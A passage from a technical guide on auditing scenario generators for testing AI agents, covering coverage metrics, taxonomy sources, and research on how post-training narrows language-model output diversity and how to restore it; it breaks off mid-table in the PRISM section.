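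Karumuri and colleagues treat this as a possible ceiling on coverage for large specifications. The evidence is thin, because Illustrator also had the fewest scenarios. Its 27 scenarios used about 3.3 tools each, or roughly 90 tool calls in total, and 90 calls spread at random over 64 tools would reach about 48 of them. The small sample therefore explains part of the shortfall, and the generator's tendency to use certain tools may explain the rest. Generating more Illustrator scenarios would help to show whether the ceiling is real.

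A scenario set can also cover every tool but use some far more often than others. The team measured this unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all tools appear equally often and approaches 1 when a few dominate. Coverage was complete for both the database Redis and the browser tool Selenium, but the coefficient was 0.15 for Redis and 0.68 for Selenium.

AgentAssay measures coverage from records of the agent's runs. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, defines five dimensions:

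| Dimension | Definition |
|---|---|
| Tools | Tools used, divided by tools available |
| Decision paths | Distinct sequences of actions and tools, divided by an estimate of how many are feasible |
| States | 1 − e^(−s/λ), where s is the number of distinct simplified states seen and λ the number expected |
| Boundaries | Extreme parameter values tested, divided by all those listed |
| Models | Language models tested, divided by those the agent should support |

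The overall score is the geometric mean of the five dimension scores, so a zero in any dimension makes it zero. A scenario set with no boundary tests therefore scores zero, even if its tool coverage is good.

The path score tends to be too high when the number of feasible paths is estimated with Chao1, one of Bhardwaj's two methods, because Chao1 gives a lower bound. As Bhardwaj acknowledges, the score can also fall when testing finds a new path. For example, if testing has found 24 paths, nine of them seen once and four seen twice, the score is 24/34.1, or 70%. If the next run finds a new path, the score drops to 25/37.5, or 67%.

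The state score has a different oddity. Seeing exactly as many states as expected gives 63%, so the figure isn't a share of anything.

Like the fingerprints of runs, these scores depend on the agent being tested, so run-based coverage can supplement a taxonomy of scenarios but can't replace it.

### When the generator writes the taxonomy

Building a taxonomy by hand is slow, but a taxonomy written by the generator can omit the same things as its scenarios. For example, if developers ask the generator to list the disturbances that can occur in a market, it might list only the five it usually writes about. If trading halts are not among them, the set would have 100% coverage despite containing no trading halts.

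In an analysis of 1,000 taxonomies written by models, *TaxoBench* (2026) found errors such as missing core subfields that experts recognize. Splitting the work into several steps doesn't help if the same model does all of them, because a distinction it overlooks at the first step is unlikely to return later. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), for example, used Gemini 3 Flash to propose labels for the skills that a set of grading criteria tests, name the clusters, merge them into a taxonomy and assign the criteria to it.

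Models do better when they work from real material. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, gave two automated methods the raw data, including bug reports and code, behind eight taxonomies by software researchers. With five different models, the generated categories approximately matched 77 to 90% of the experts' categories. Applying the categories consistently was harder, and agreement between model annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.49 to 0.65. The experiment doesn't show what the models would have produced from memory, which is the case the objection describes.

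The usual reply is to take the categories from independent sources, such as regulations, specifications and incident records. REGATTA is the best evidence for this approach, since its checklist revealed 22 requirements that no suite had covered. The checklist was not fully independent, because Claude drafted some of the items and a Claude model was also one of the generators and the main judge. Tying each item to a cited source probably helped, but the audit shows that an item can cite a source and still be wrong.

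Each kind of source also has its own gaps. Regulations cover what their drafters foresaw. A specification lists an agent's tools but not everything people will use them for. Incident records contain only past failures that someone noticed.

Human experts also overlook cases, so a generator can add valid categories to a list that people wrote. Qi, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Generalizing Test Cases for Comprehensive Test Scenario Coverage* that software developers often add important tests late, sometimes only after a bug has appeared. Their tool uses a language model to derive further tests from a single existing one. They submitted 27 of the tool's tests that developers had overlooked, and the projects' developers accepted 16.

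The best taxonomy combines the generator's list with the one from incident records, and the overlap between them gives a rough estimate of how many kinds of scenario are still missing. If the generator proposes 12 kinds of disturbance and the incident records contain 10, with 6 in common, the combined list has 16. The estimated total would be 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 if the lists were independent. Real lists tend to share the well-known cases and miss the same obscure ones, so the true total is probably higher.

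The objection is therefore right about a taxonomy that the generator wrote alone. Full coverage of that taxonomy shows only that the generator can write scenarios for the categories it proposed. Independent sources make the coverage figure more meaningful, although they can't make the list complete. The auditor should draft the taxonomy from those sources first, then add the generator's suggestions, record where each category came from, and report coverage of the independent categories separately.

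## Testing whether the generator is narrower than its base model

A scenario set can have gaps because the prompt was narrow, because the training text rarely mentions a situation, or because post-training made the generator favour a few answers. An auditor can check whether post-training had this effect by giving the same prompts to the generator's base model, which has not been post-trained. If the base model writes a wider range of valid scenarios, post-training probably narrowed the generator. If the base model's range is just as narrow, a less heavily tuned model will probably not help, and the auditor should look at the prompt first.

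The test requires a published base model. Several open families, including Olmo, Llama and Qwen, have one, but closed models such as GPT-4o do not. For a closed generator, an auditor can only extrapolate from open models or compare the output with a different reference, such as scenarios written by people.

### Setting up the comparison

1. Write about 20 briefs, covering different markets and roles. A base model continues text and doesn't reliably follow requests, so lay each brief out as a document with two or three sample scenarios and a heading for the next one.
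2. Give exactly the same text to the base model, the finished generator and any published checkpoints in between.
3. Draw at least 16 scenarios per brief from each model, each in a separate call, with the same temperature and token cut-offs. Delete whatever the base model writes after the scenario ends.
4. Have someone mark each scenario as valid or invalid without knowing which model wrote it.
5. Score the spread over all scenarios, then over the valid ones alone. For each brief, use equal numbers from each model.
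6. Take the difference between the models within each brief, and resample the briefs to get an interval. Scenarios from one brief share its peculiarities, so 20 briefs with 16 scenarios each are closer to 20 observations than to 320.

The comparison with the base model should use the plain document for both models, so that only the weights differ. The generator normally receives prompts in a chat format, with special markers around each turn. This format can itself reduce variety, so it is worth running the generator a second time this way.

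Step 5 asks for two scores because base models write more invalid scenarios, and incoherent text can raise a diversity score. The second score is called quality-filtered diversity. Even this leaves a choice about how to count. In an invented example, 30% of a base model's scenarios are valid, and they fall evenly into 40 situations. The post-trained model's scenarios are 95% valid but fall into only 25 situations. On average, the counts would be:

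| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid scenarios in 100 attempts | 30 | 95 |
| Distinct situations among them | 21 | 24 |
| Distinct situations in 30 valid scenarios | 21 | 18 |

The post-trained model is narrower, but it produces more distinct valid situations in 100 attempts. The base model overtakes it after about 130 attempts each, because the post-trained model has almost run out of situations. A developer who needs 20 scenarios might reasonably prefer the post-trained model, but it can't produce 35 different situations with this prompt.

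### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Researchers have compared models before and after post-training for several years. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people are predicted to prefer. They found that it made answers more alike, both for a single prompt and across different prompts. In a scenario set, similarity across prompts could mean that a brief about grain and a brief about oil lead to the same plot.

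Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, build on such studies by measuring the loss at each stage. They used Olmo 3, an open family of models with published checkpoints for every stage. The 13 models they tested all have about 7 billion parameters:

- the base model
- three "Think" checkpoints, which write out their reasoning before answering: one after supervised fine-tuning, one after preference optimization and one after reinforcement learning
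- three "Instruct" checkpoints, which go through the same stages but answer directly
- six "RL-Zero" models, made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model

Each model answered prompts from 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. The team drew 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and removed the Think models' reasoning before scoring. The main measure was mean pairwise cosine distance, computed with the same embedding model as in the SOTOPIA-TOM audit. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

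| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Distance retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The two full pipelines ended up almost equally narrow, although they lost their variety at different stages. They aren't independent, because Instruct training starts from the Think checkpoint that had already lost 62%. Instruct's supervised fine-tuning then restored some variety. The team explains the difference mainly by the fine-tuning data, which came from two models for Think and from a wider mix of sources for Instruct.

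The Vendi score, which could be at most 16, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 in both pipelines. The final Think model scored 1.3 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, but low diversity is hardly a problem there because each question has one right answer and often one obvious method. On stories, which are a better guide to scenario writing, the score fell from 6.9 to 2.6.

Word variety often moved in the opposite direction. The team counted distinct runs of one to five words, adjusted for the length of the text. For stories, this measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the final Think model, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Both final models had more word variety than the base model on ten of the 15 tasks and less on the other five, which were mostly mathematics and code. An auditor who measured only word variety would often conclude that post-training had made the generator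 more varied.

A third measure used a classifier that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. By this measure, stories from the final Think model were almost as varied as the base model's (1.12 compared with 1.16). But the classifier compares stories sentence by sentence, so it may count a change of name or place as a difference even if the plot is the same.

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety in stories, but this doesn't show that reinforcement learning can improve a scenario generator without narrowing it. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. None of their rewards was for creative writing, so the training probably had little effect on story writing. On GSM8K, they solved 50 to 61% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model.

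Temperature doesn't explain the losses. The base model's recommended temperature is 1.0, and running it at 0.6 reduced its embedding distance by only 11%. The matched setting therefore made the base model look slightly narrower than it normally is.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think models are narrow because they reason before answering. They suppressed the reasoning by filling in an empty reasoning block and concluded that this restored no diversity on any task, but their own scores for summaries contradict that. On Reddit posts, the distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and it also rose substantially on both sets of news articles. The summaries also got worse. On the Reddit posts, the judge preferred them to reference summaries 13% of the time, down from 38%. Some of the new variety may therefore consist of bad summaries, but we can't tell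 how much without a quality-filtered score for summaries.

### Removed errors and real narrowing

Six of the tasks have answers that a program can check, so the team could measure the distance between correct answers separately. If that distance falls almost as much as the distance between all answers, most of the loss is real narrowing. If it hardly falls, post-training mainly reduced the variety of mistakes. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model, and its last column divides the fall in distance among correct answers by the fall among all answers.

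| Task | Distance, all answers | Distance, correct answers | Share that is real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
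| HumanEval (programs) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's text reports a similar pattern for most tasks but attributes only 38% of the loss on MBPP to real narrowing. Its published scores give 62%, so the two parts of the loss may be swapped in the text. Either way, the shares vary too much between tasks for a single correction to convert a loss among all outputs into a loss among valid ones.

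The HumanEval row is also the least reliable. The base model solved few of these problems, and the distance between correct answers can be measured only on problems with at least two. Those are probably the easier problems, so the base and Instruct models' figures cover different mixes of problems. An auditor should compare valid scenarios only on briefs where both models wrote enough of them, and report how many briefs this excludes.

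### Choosing from a known distribution

Pairwise distances show that one model is narrower than another, but they don't show how varied either model ought to be. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, avoided this problem by giving models a distribution to follow. For example, the prompt might ask for A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. They repeated each prompt in 200 separate calls and measured the total-variation distance between the requested shares p and the observed shares q:

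TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

A distance of 0 means a perfect match, and 1 means no overlap. A model that always answers A in this example has a distance of 0.30.

On five such distributions, the instruction-tuned models did worse on average than their own base models in all three families:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

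The base models weren't reliable either. All three missed both uneven five-way distributions by 0.30 or more. Llama's instruction-tuned version also did better than its base model on the 70/30 choice, with a distance of 0.02 compared with 0.15, so there is at least one clear exception to the average.

In OLMo-2, an earlier generation of Olmo, the distance grew at every stage, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference optimization and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Each checkpoint builds on the previous one, so these figures don't show what each stage would have done by itself.

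Any long period of further training might have the same effect. Jang and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder, which shares a base model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but was further trained on trillions of tokens that weren't instructions. Its average distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203 and far below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 0.540. This is only one model, but it is good evidence against the idea that further training of any kind causes the problem.

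They also added the weight changes from post-training in steps:

weights = base weights + α × (tuned weights − base weights)

Setting α = 0 gives the base model, and α = 1 gives the tuned model. For OLMo-2's supervised fine-tuning, the distance rose from 0.236 at α = 0 to 0.317 at α = 1. It reached 0.410 at α = 1.25, a setting that exaggerates the tuning. Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern. Because the prompt stayed fixed, a difference in format can't explain the increase.

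A separate experiment used GPT-4o to answer opinion surveys in the role of people with different demographic backgrounds. For 57 of 100 combinations of persona and question, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 calls. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because a person with a settled opinion would also repeat their answer. Stronger evidence comes from pooling one answer from each of 100 personas and comparing the result with real surveys by the Pew Research Center, which gave an average distance of 0.46. When GPT-4o instead estimated the whole distribution of answers in a single call, the distance was 0.22. GPT-4o has no public base model, so this experiment can't show whether post-training was responsible.

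An auditor can check a scenario set for a gap between estimating and sampling by asking the generator how often various disturbances occur in real markets and comparing its answer with the set. If the answer includes trading halts but the set has no scenario about one, the omission isn't due to a lack of knowledge.

Small changes to the prompt can change the spread considerably. In the survey experiment, randomly varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. The base model and the generator therefore need identically worded prompts, and sampling from 20 different briefs is more informative than taking hundreds of samples from one.

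### Repetition within and between models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect little from using another company's assistant as the reference when no base model is available. It studied more than 70 models and reports detailed results for 25, each of which answered each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. The requests came from real users and asked for text ranging from metaphors to product descriptions.

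When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. When all 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Two assistants can therefore be equally narrow in the same way, and comparing them would suggest that neither has a problem.

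Jiang and colleagues found a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 between randomly paired answers, but they note that this isn't a fair baseline for answers to the same request. Their main results don't compare the models with base models, and they leave open whether pretraining data, post-training or something else causes the resemblance.

*Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) counted distinct claims and reached a different conclusion about how similar models are. The team had 27 instruction-tuned models write about 155 topics, using 200 prompt templates for each. A language model split the texts into about 70 million individual claims, and the team grouped two claims together only if each implied the other. Their diversity score is an effective number of claims, computed from each group's share of the claims with the same entropy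 formula as the order-1 Vendi score.

By this measure, the models differed substantially from one another, and the team suggests that using several models may increase variety. They avoided grouping by embedding similarity because it tends to merge a claim with its negation, so it could make two models' answers look alike when they share a topic and a main idea but assert different things. The tasks also differed, since an informative text contains many more facts than a metaphor. For market scenarios, both results could easily be true: two generators might both write mostly about shortages but give the agent different choices. An auditor has to check the decisive facts before ruling out a second generator.

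This study used a web search as its reference. The first 40 Google results for each topic contained an effective 3,110 claims on average, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. That makes GPT-5 about 16% less diverse than the search (the paper's figure of 18.6% is the search's lead over GPT-5). The real gap is probably larger because 40 pages captured only a small part of what a search could find. Newer versions were more diverse in three of the four model families, and smaller models tended to be more diverse than larger ones. Giving the models search results also increased their diversity. All 27 models were already instruction-tuned, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, but it does show that an outside reference can expose a shortfall the models share.

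Wright and colleagues also corrected for a bias that affects comparisons with a base model. When sample sizes are equal, the sample from a narrow source covers more of its source's range than the sample from a broad source does, so the measured gap is too small. They estimated how complete each sample was, as 1 minus a refined Good–Turing estimate, and then shrank the more complete samples until all were equally complete. If a base model's sample is 60% complete and the generator's is 90%, the auditor would shrink the generator's sample until it is 60% complete before comparing how many kinds of situation each contains. Equal sample sizes are still the right choice for comparing two sets that a developer might use.

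### Evidence that post-training can increase variety

Some studies don't find a simple loss of diversity after post-training. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Shypula and colleagues showed in 2025 that preference-tuned models retain higher diversity among high-quality outputs. A model that rarely produces working answers can't produce many different ones in a fixed number of attempts, so counting distinct valid outputs favours post-trained models. In the invented example with 100 attempts, the post-trained model scored higher on this count even though it was narrower.

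The Olmo 3 results on code partly support this view. On HumanEval, correct programs from the final Instruct model varied as much in structure as those from the base model, with an average distance of 0.59 for both. This agrees with the small share of real narrowing in the HumanEval row of the table. On MBPP, the average distance between correct programs fell from 0.93 to 0.69, so removing errors doesn't account for every loss of diversity in code.

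Guo and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2025), scored several types of diversity separately and found that the effects differed by type. Supervised fine-tuning had little effect in their study, which is hard to reconcile with the 62% loss in the Think models. Karouzos and colleagues think the breadth of the fine-tuning data explains the disagreement. This is plausible because the broader Instruct data partly reversed the loss, but no experiment has yet varied the number of sources while holding everything else fixed.

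Comparing whole scenarios can also hide the variety within each one. According to Dhingra, current models tend to combine several perspectives in one answer, which makes their answers differ less from one another. Such a generator might put a shortage, a fraud and a breakdown into every scenario. The scenarios' embeddings would be similar, even though each scenario contained more problems than one from the base model. The set would still be a poor test, because the developer couldn't tell which of the three problems caused a failure.

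Most of these results are compatible because they measure different things. Post-training often increases the variety of words and the number of usable answers per attempt, but reduces the number of different ideas in a fixed number of answers. For a scenario set, the number of different ideas matters most if the developer can generate many candidates and discard the invalid ones. If checking candidates takes a lot of work, the number of distinct valid scenarios per hour of work is a better basis for choosing a generator.

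### From stories, code and surveys to test scenarios

None of these studies tested scenarios for AI agents, so an auditor has to judge which tasks come closest. Stories, like scenarios, have invented characters, settings and problems. Both full Olmo 3 pipelines retained only 37% of the base model's distance on stories. But the judge model picked the final models' stories over the base model's in 97% of comparisons, which suggests that many of the base model's stories were poor. There is no quality-filtered score for stories, so the loss of distance among good ones is unknown and may be smaller.

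IFEval resembles scenario writing in another way, because its prompts ask for fairly free text that must satisfy explicit constraints, just as a scenario must fit the simulator. About nine-tenths of the Instruct model's loss of diversity on IFEval remained among the valid answers. This is probably the best reason to expect real narrowing in scenarios. But a text can meet a word limit and still make no sense, so "valid" means less on IFEval than in an audit.

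Code is a weaker guide to scenario writing because a program either passes its tests or fails, and many short problems have an obvious solution, whereas a brief for a market scenario should have hundreds of good answers. Surveys are even less like scenario writing as a whole, but they do resemble one part of it, the choice of a category. An auditor can copy the method of Jang and colleagues by asking both models, in 200 separate calls, to pick one of five disturbances with equal probability. This takes a few minutes and needs no judgement about validity. It tests only whether the generator can choose evenly from a list, so a model that does well may still write the same shortage every time it picks "shortage".

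The comparisons with base models also used small models, of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Developers are likely to use much larger generators, for which matched base models are often unavailable. The direction of the effect is consistent enough to suspect narrowing in a large generator, but not to assume that a figure such as 38% applies to it.

Even a clear result in the auditor's own test doesn't show whether the generator is varied enough, because the base model may also lack variety. Suppose that, in equal samples of valid scenarios, the base model covers six kinds of disturbance and the generator covers four. The generator is narrower, but if the real market has 15 kinds, switching to the base model would still leave at least nine missing.

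## Why post-training narrows output, and choosing or retraining the generator

Comparing a generator with its base model can show that post-training narrowed its output, but choosing a remedy also requires some idea of the cause. Researchers have proposed several causes: people's taste for familiar text, the way reinforcement learning treats small differences in reward, narrow fine-tuning data, and chat templates. More than one can affect the same model.

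### A preference for familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace much of the narrowing to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Raters may therefore prefer a typical answer to an unusual one of equal quality, a preference the team calls typicality bias, and a model trained on their ratings learns it too.

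The derivation starts from the reward r that an answer y receives in training. It is the answer's true quality q plus a bonus for typicality, measured by the probability p that the base model gives the answer:

r(y) = q(y) + α ln p(y)

The number α is the strength of the bias. Training then looks for the distribution π that maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

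(average of r under π) − β × KL(π ‖ p), where KL(π ‖ p) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / p(y))

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. The setting β controls the weight of the penalty. The best possible π multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1:

π(y) ∝ p(y) exp(r(y)/β) = p(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(q(y)/β)

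Among equally good answers, the last factor is constant, so the result is the base distribution raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α is positive, the power is greater than 1, which makes common answers more likely and rare ones less likely.

The team estimated α using a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers to the same prompt and tested whether the answer that had the higher probability under a base model also got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07.

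Suppose a base model picks among three equally good disturbances with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With α = 0.57 and an assumed β of 0.1, the power is 6.7, and the probabilities become about 97%, 3% and 0.2%.

This example exaggerates the effect on long texts. The team fitted α to the average log-probability per token, so the power for an answer of T tokens is 1 + α/(βT). That is 6.7 for a one-token answer but only 1.02 for a 300-token scenario, which would leave the three probabilities almost unchanged. The effect would be strong again with a much smaller β, such as 0.001, which gives a power of 2.9 at 300 tokens.

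The estimate may also reflect real differences in quality, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity. In four further preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 54 to 62% of the time. These answers weren't matched for correctness, and GPT-4 rather than people rated one dataset.

Supervised fine-tuning can reduce diversity before a model sees any preference data, so typicality bias in that data can't explain the whole loss. Zhang and colleagues had successive checkpoints of the open model Tulu 3 write poems, and measured diversity as the mean pairwise distance in percent. It roughly halved at each stage, from 45.4 for the base model to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning, and then to 10.8 after preference optimization.

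### Small differences in reward

The same formula predicts narrowing even if raters have no bias. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use it to compare two answers:

π(y₁) / π(y₂) = p(y₁) / p(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

A β of 0.001 is reportedly common. If the base model finds two answers equally probable and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward answer ends up e^100 (more than 10^43) times as likely. Even a difference of 0.01, which might just be noise in the reward model, makes it about 22,000 times as likely. A training run that worked perfectly would therefore leave almost no variety.

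In mathematics, every correct answer typically gets a reward of 1. When rewards are equal, the exponential factor is 1, so correct answers keep the ratios they had in the base model, whatever the value of β. The probabilities of 50, 30 and 20% would stay in those proportions. Typicality bias turns them into 97, 3 and 0.2% because it gives equally good answers unequal rewards. The two accounts are compatible because one explains where a difference in reward comes from and the other why a small difference matters so much.

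Other researchers attribute collapse to different parts of the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing the average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the KL penalty only counteracts it. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. Training normally minimizes the reverse KL, which many researchers expect to settle on one mode. They expect the forward KL, which swaps the two distributions, to cover all modes.

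GX-Chen and colleagues dispute that last explanation. They argue that the contrast between the two divergences holds when a model is too simple to match its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to match the target with either divergence, so if the target is concentrated, the model will be too. Using forward KL as the penalty gives a different target, which can also be concentrated. Their argument is about the optimum, and a real training run may stop well short of it. Even so, it is a reason for developers to look at the rewards and β before changing the type of penalty.

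### Narrow fine-tuning data and chat templates

Rewards can't explain why supervised fine-tuning reduces diversity, because it doesn't use them. Springer and colleagues propose that fine-tuning examples teach a model what to write about as well as how to answer, and that these examples cover far fewer subjects than the pretraining text. They had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of several sizes write stories, used a judge model to label attributes such as location and genre, and measured the entropy of the labels. Stories became more varied with model size for base models but less varied for instruction-tuned models.

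In the team's own training runs, variety fell as a model fitted the fine-tuning data more closely and as the number of examples grew. Narrow data would produce this pattern, but the evidence is indirect because the runs did not vary the breadth of the examples.

Chat templates, with their special markers, may add to the problem. Both Zhang's and Springer's teams cite work by Yun and colleagues (2025) on how a rigid format restricts output. Templates can't be the whole cause, because Jang and colleagues kept the prompt the same and still saw narrowing increase with the weight changes from post-training.

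### The lighthouse keeper in the training data

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno looked for the origin of one recurring pattern in stories written by language models. They ran five short prompts, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each on four models. Of the 20,000 stories, 51% contained a lighthouse, and 88% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "keeper" and "clockmaker". One of the models was an Olmo model, and Olmo 3's training data is public, so they could count how often those words occur in it.

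| Text | "Elias" per million words |
|---|---|
| Contemporary novels | 2.7 |
| Fiction in the pretraining data | 4.0 |
| Stories in the post-training data | 52.7 |
| Generated stories | 2,428 |

The name is much more common in the post-training stories than in novels, but the generated stories use it 46 times as often as the post-training stories do. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, about 4%, contain any of the 11 words. The models therefore aren't simply reproducing the frequencies in their training text.

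The share of post-training stories with these words rises from 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. This might mean that the later stages favour such stories, but the study counted only the preferred answers in the preference pairs. If the words are just as common in the rejected answers, the pairs don't train a model to favour them. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the other post-training stories, and towards harmless lighthouse keepers, but they leave that question to future work.

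Typicality bias doesn't easily explain the name "Elias" either. Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so the bias alone can't turn a name the base model rarely produces into the most common one. The base model may use "Elias" more often after "Write a story" than its training text does on average. Sampling a few thousand stories from the base model would show whether it does.

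### Evidence that would separate the causes

Each explanation predicts a different result if a developer changes one part of the training or the prompt and holds the rest fixed:

| Suspected cause | Experiment | Result if the cause is important |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality bias | Train on preference pairs whose two answers are equally probable under the base model | Much less narrowing |
| Small reward differences | Give all answers above a quality threshold the same reward | Good answers keep the base model's proportions |
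| Narrow fine-tuning data | Vary the breadth of the examples but not their number | The variety of the output follows that of the examples |
| Chat template | Run the same model with and without the template | Variety returns when the template is gone |

Only the last experiment needs no training. With an open model, an auditor can also use the 200 picks from a list of disturbances to compare how the choices rank before and after post-training. If typicality bias is the only cause, the ranking stays the same and the logarithm of the ratio between any two choices' shares grows by the same factor. If the post-trained model's most frequent pick was only the base model's third most frequent, something else must have contributed.

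### Drafting with a base model

The remedies that change the generator differ greatly in the access they require:

| Remedy | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Choosing or mixing generators | Ordinary access to several models |
| Drafting with a base model | A published base model, but no training |
| Fine-tuning on human examples | Weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service |
| Rewarding variety | Weights and a reinforcement learning system |
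| PRISM | Weights, both for training and for later use |
| Annotation-anchored training | Control over pretraining |

*BARE* (2025) has a base model write drafts and an instruction-tuned model refine them, so that the base model supplies variety and the second model controls quality. Models trained on the resulting data did better than models trained on data from either generator alone. This is encouraging, but it measures how useful the texts are as training data, and a test set has different requirements.

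For the market set, the base model would continue a document of sample scenarios, and the usual generator would rewrite each draft to fit the simulator. The rewrite could remove the variety the base model adds, for example by turning an unusual disturbance into another shortage, so the auditor should compare each scenario's decisive facts before and after it. Each scenario takes at least two model calls, and the prompts take work to prepare. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) notes that base models often need fragile prompts and carefully engineered examples.

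That paper's own method is to rewrite real texts. Removing toxic content from a dataset this way produced text that was slightly more diverse than the original and much more diverse than a set of synthetic conversations. A developer with records of real market incidents could have a model turn each one into a scenario. This doesn't require a base model, but any gaps in the records will carry over to the scenario set.

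### Choosing among several generators

Liu and colleagues tested whether a program could choose the best generator for each request. They collected 50 answers per request from each of 18 open models and scored each set by "diversity coverage", the total quality of its distinct answers divided by the highest total possible. They then trained a router, a small classifier that predicts from the request which model will score highest.

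| Choice of model | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|
| A random model for each request | 18.1% |
| The best single model for all requests | 23.8% |
| The router's choice | 26.3% |
| The best model for each request, known afterwards | 33.0% |

The router scored higher than the best single model because its answers were better on average, although it gave fewer distinct ones. It gave 38.1 distinct answers per request with an average quality of 3.6, compared with 42.6 and 3.0 for the single model. Choosing models at random did worse than always using the best one, so adding generators without testing them can lower the score. On a different set of requests, the same router scored 39.3% and the single model 38.6%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

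Training a router takes a lot of work because someone must first collect and score answers from every model. The best version also runs each request through all 18 models to read their internal states, which requires access to their weights. A version with a separate text encoder scored 25.7% and could in principle choose among closed models.

A developer with one market to cover can draw 30 scenarios from each candidate generator, count the distinct valid ones, and check which situations only one generator produces. This is simpler than using a router, which a single market doesn't require. The small trial will also show whether a second generator adds much. It may not, because models from different companies often give similar answers.

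### Rewarding variety

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a change to the reward called MARA. It leaves answers below a quality threshold alone. Every answer y above the threshold gets the reward

r(z) + β (ln p(z) − ln p(y))

where z is the good answer that the base model finds most probable. In the example with base probabilities of 50, 30 and 20%, and with β = 0.1, the 30% answer gets a bonus of 0.05 and the 20% answer a bonus of 0.09. The optimum then gives each a probability of one third. The team reports greater variety without a loss of quality in language models and in models that design molecules.

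The method's weakness for scenarios is that it equalizes the probabilities of texts rather than situations. If there are 1,000 acceptable ways to write about a shortage and ten to write about a breakdown, shortages would still make up 99% of the output. The least probable answers also get the largest bonus, so the method would reward nonsense if the quality judge were lenient.

*Forty Shades of Blue* trains one model to behave differently in each of several numbered modes. Training rewards an answer for being different only if its quality exceeds a threshold set for that prompt, which limits the model's incentive to write nonsense. A developer could then run the same brief in every mode. Preference optimization can use a similar rule by choosing training pairs in which an unusual good answer is preferred over a common one.

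All these methods need access to the model's weights, a training system and a reliable measure of quality. If the diversity reward comes from embeddings, the model may learn to vary whatever changes the embedding most, such as the scenery.

### PRISM and annotation-anchored training

PRISM, by Xu and colleagues, trains a model on a varied set of answers to each prompt. Several teacher models write candidate answers, and a program selects a small group that covers as many different features as possible. Training then adds random noise to the embeddings of a few special tokens in the prompt. Because the same prompt appears with different answers and different noise, the model can learn to use the noise to choose which answer to write. Fresh noise at generation time then leads to different answers.

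The team trained two small models on 10,000 creative writing prompts. The table shows the short story results for one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Diversity is the mean pairwise distance in percent, and judge models scored quality from 0 to 100.

| Training | Diversity | Quality |
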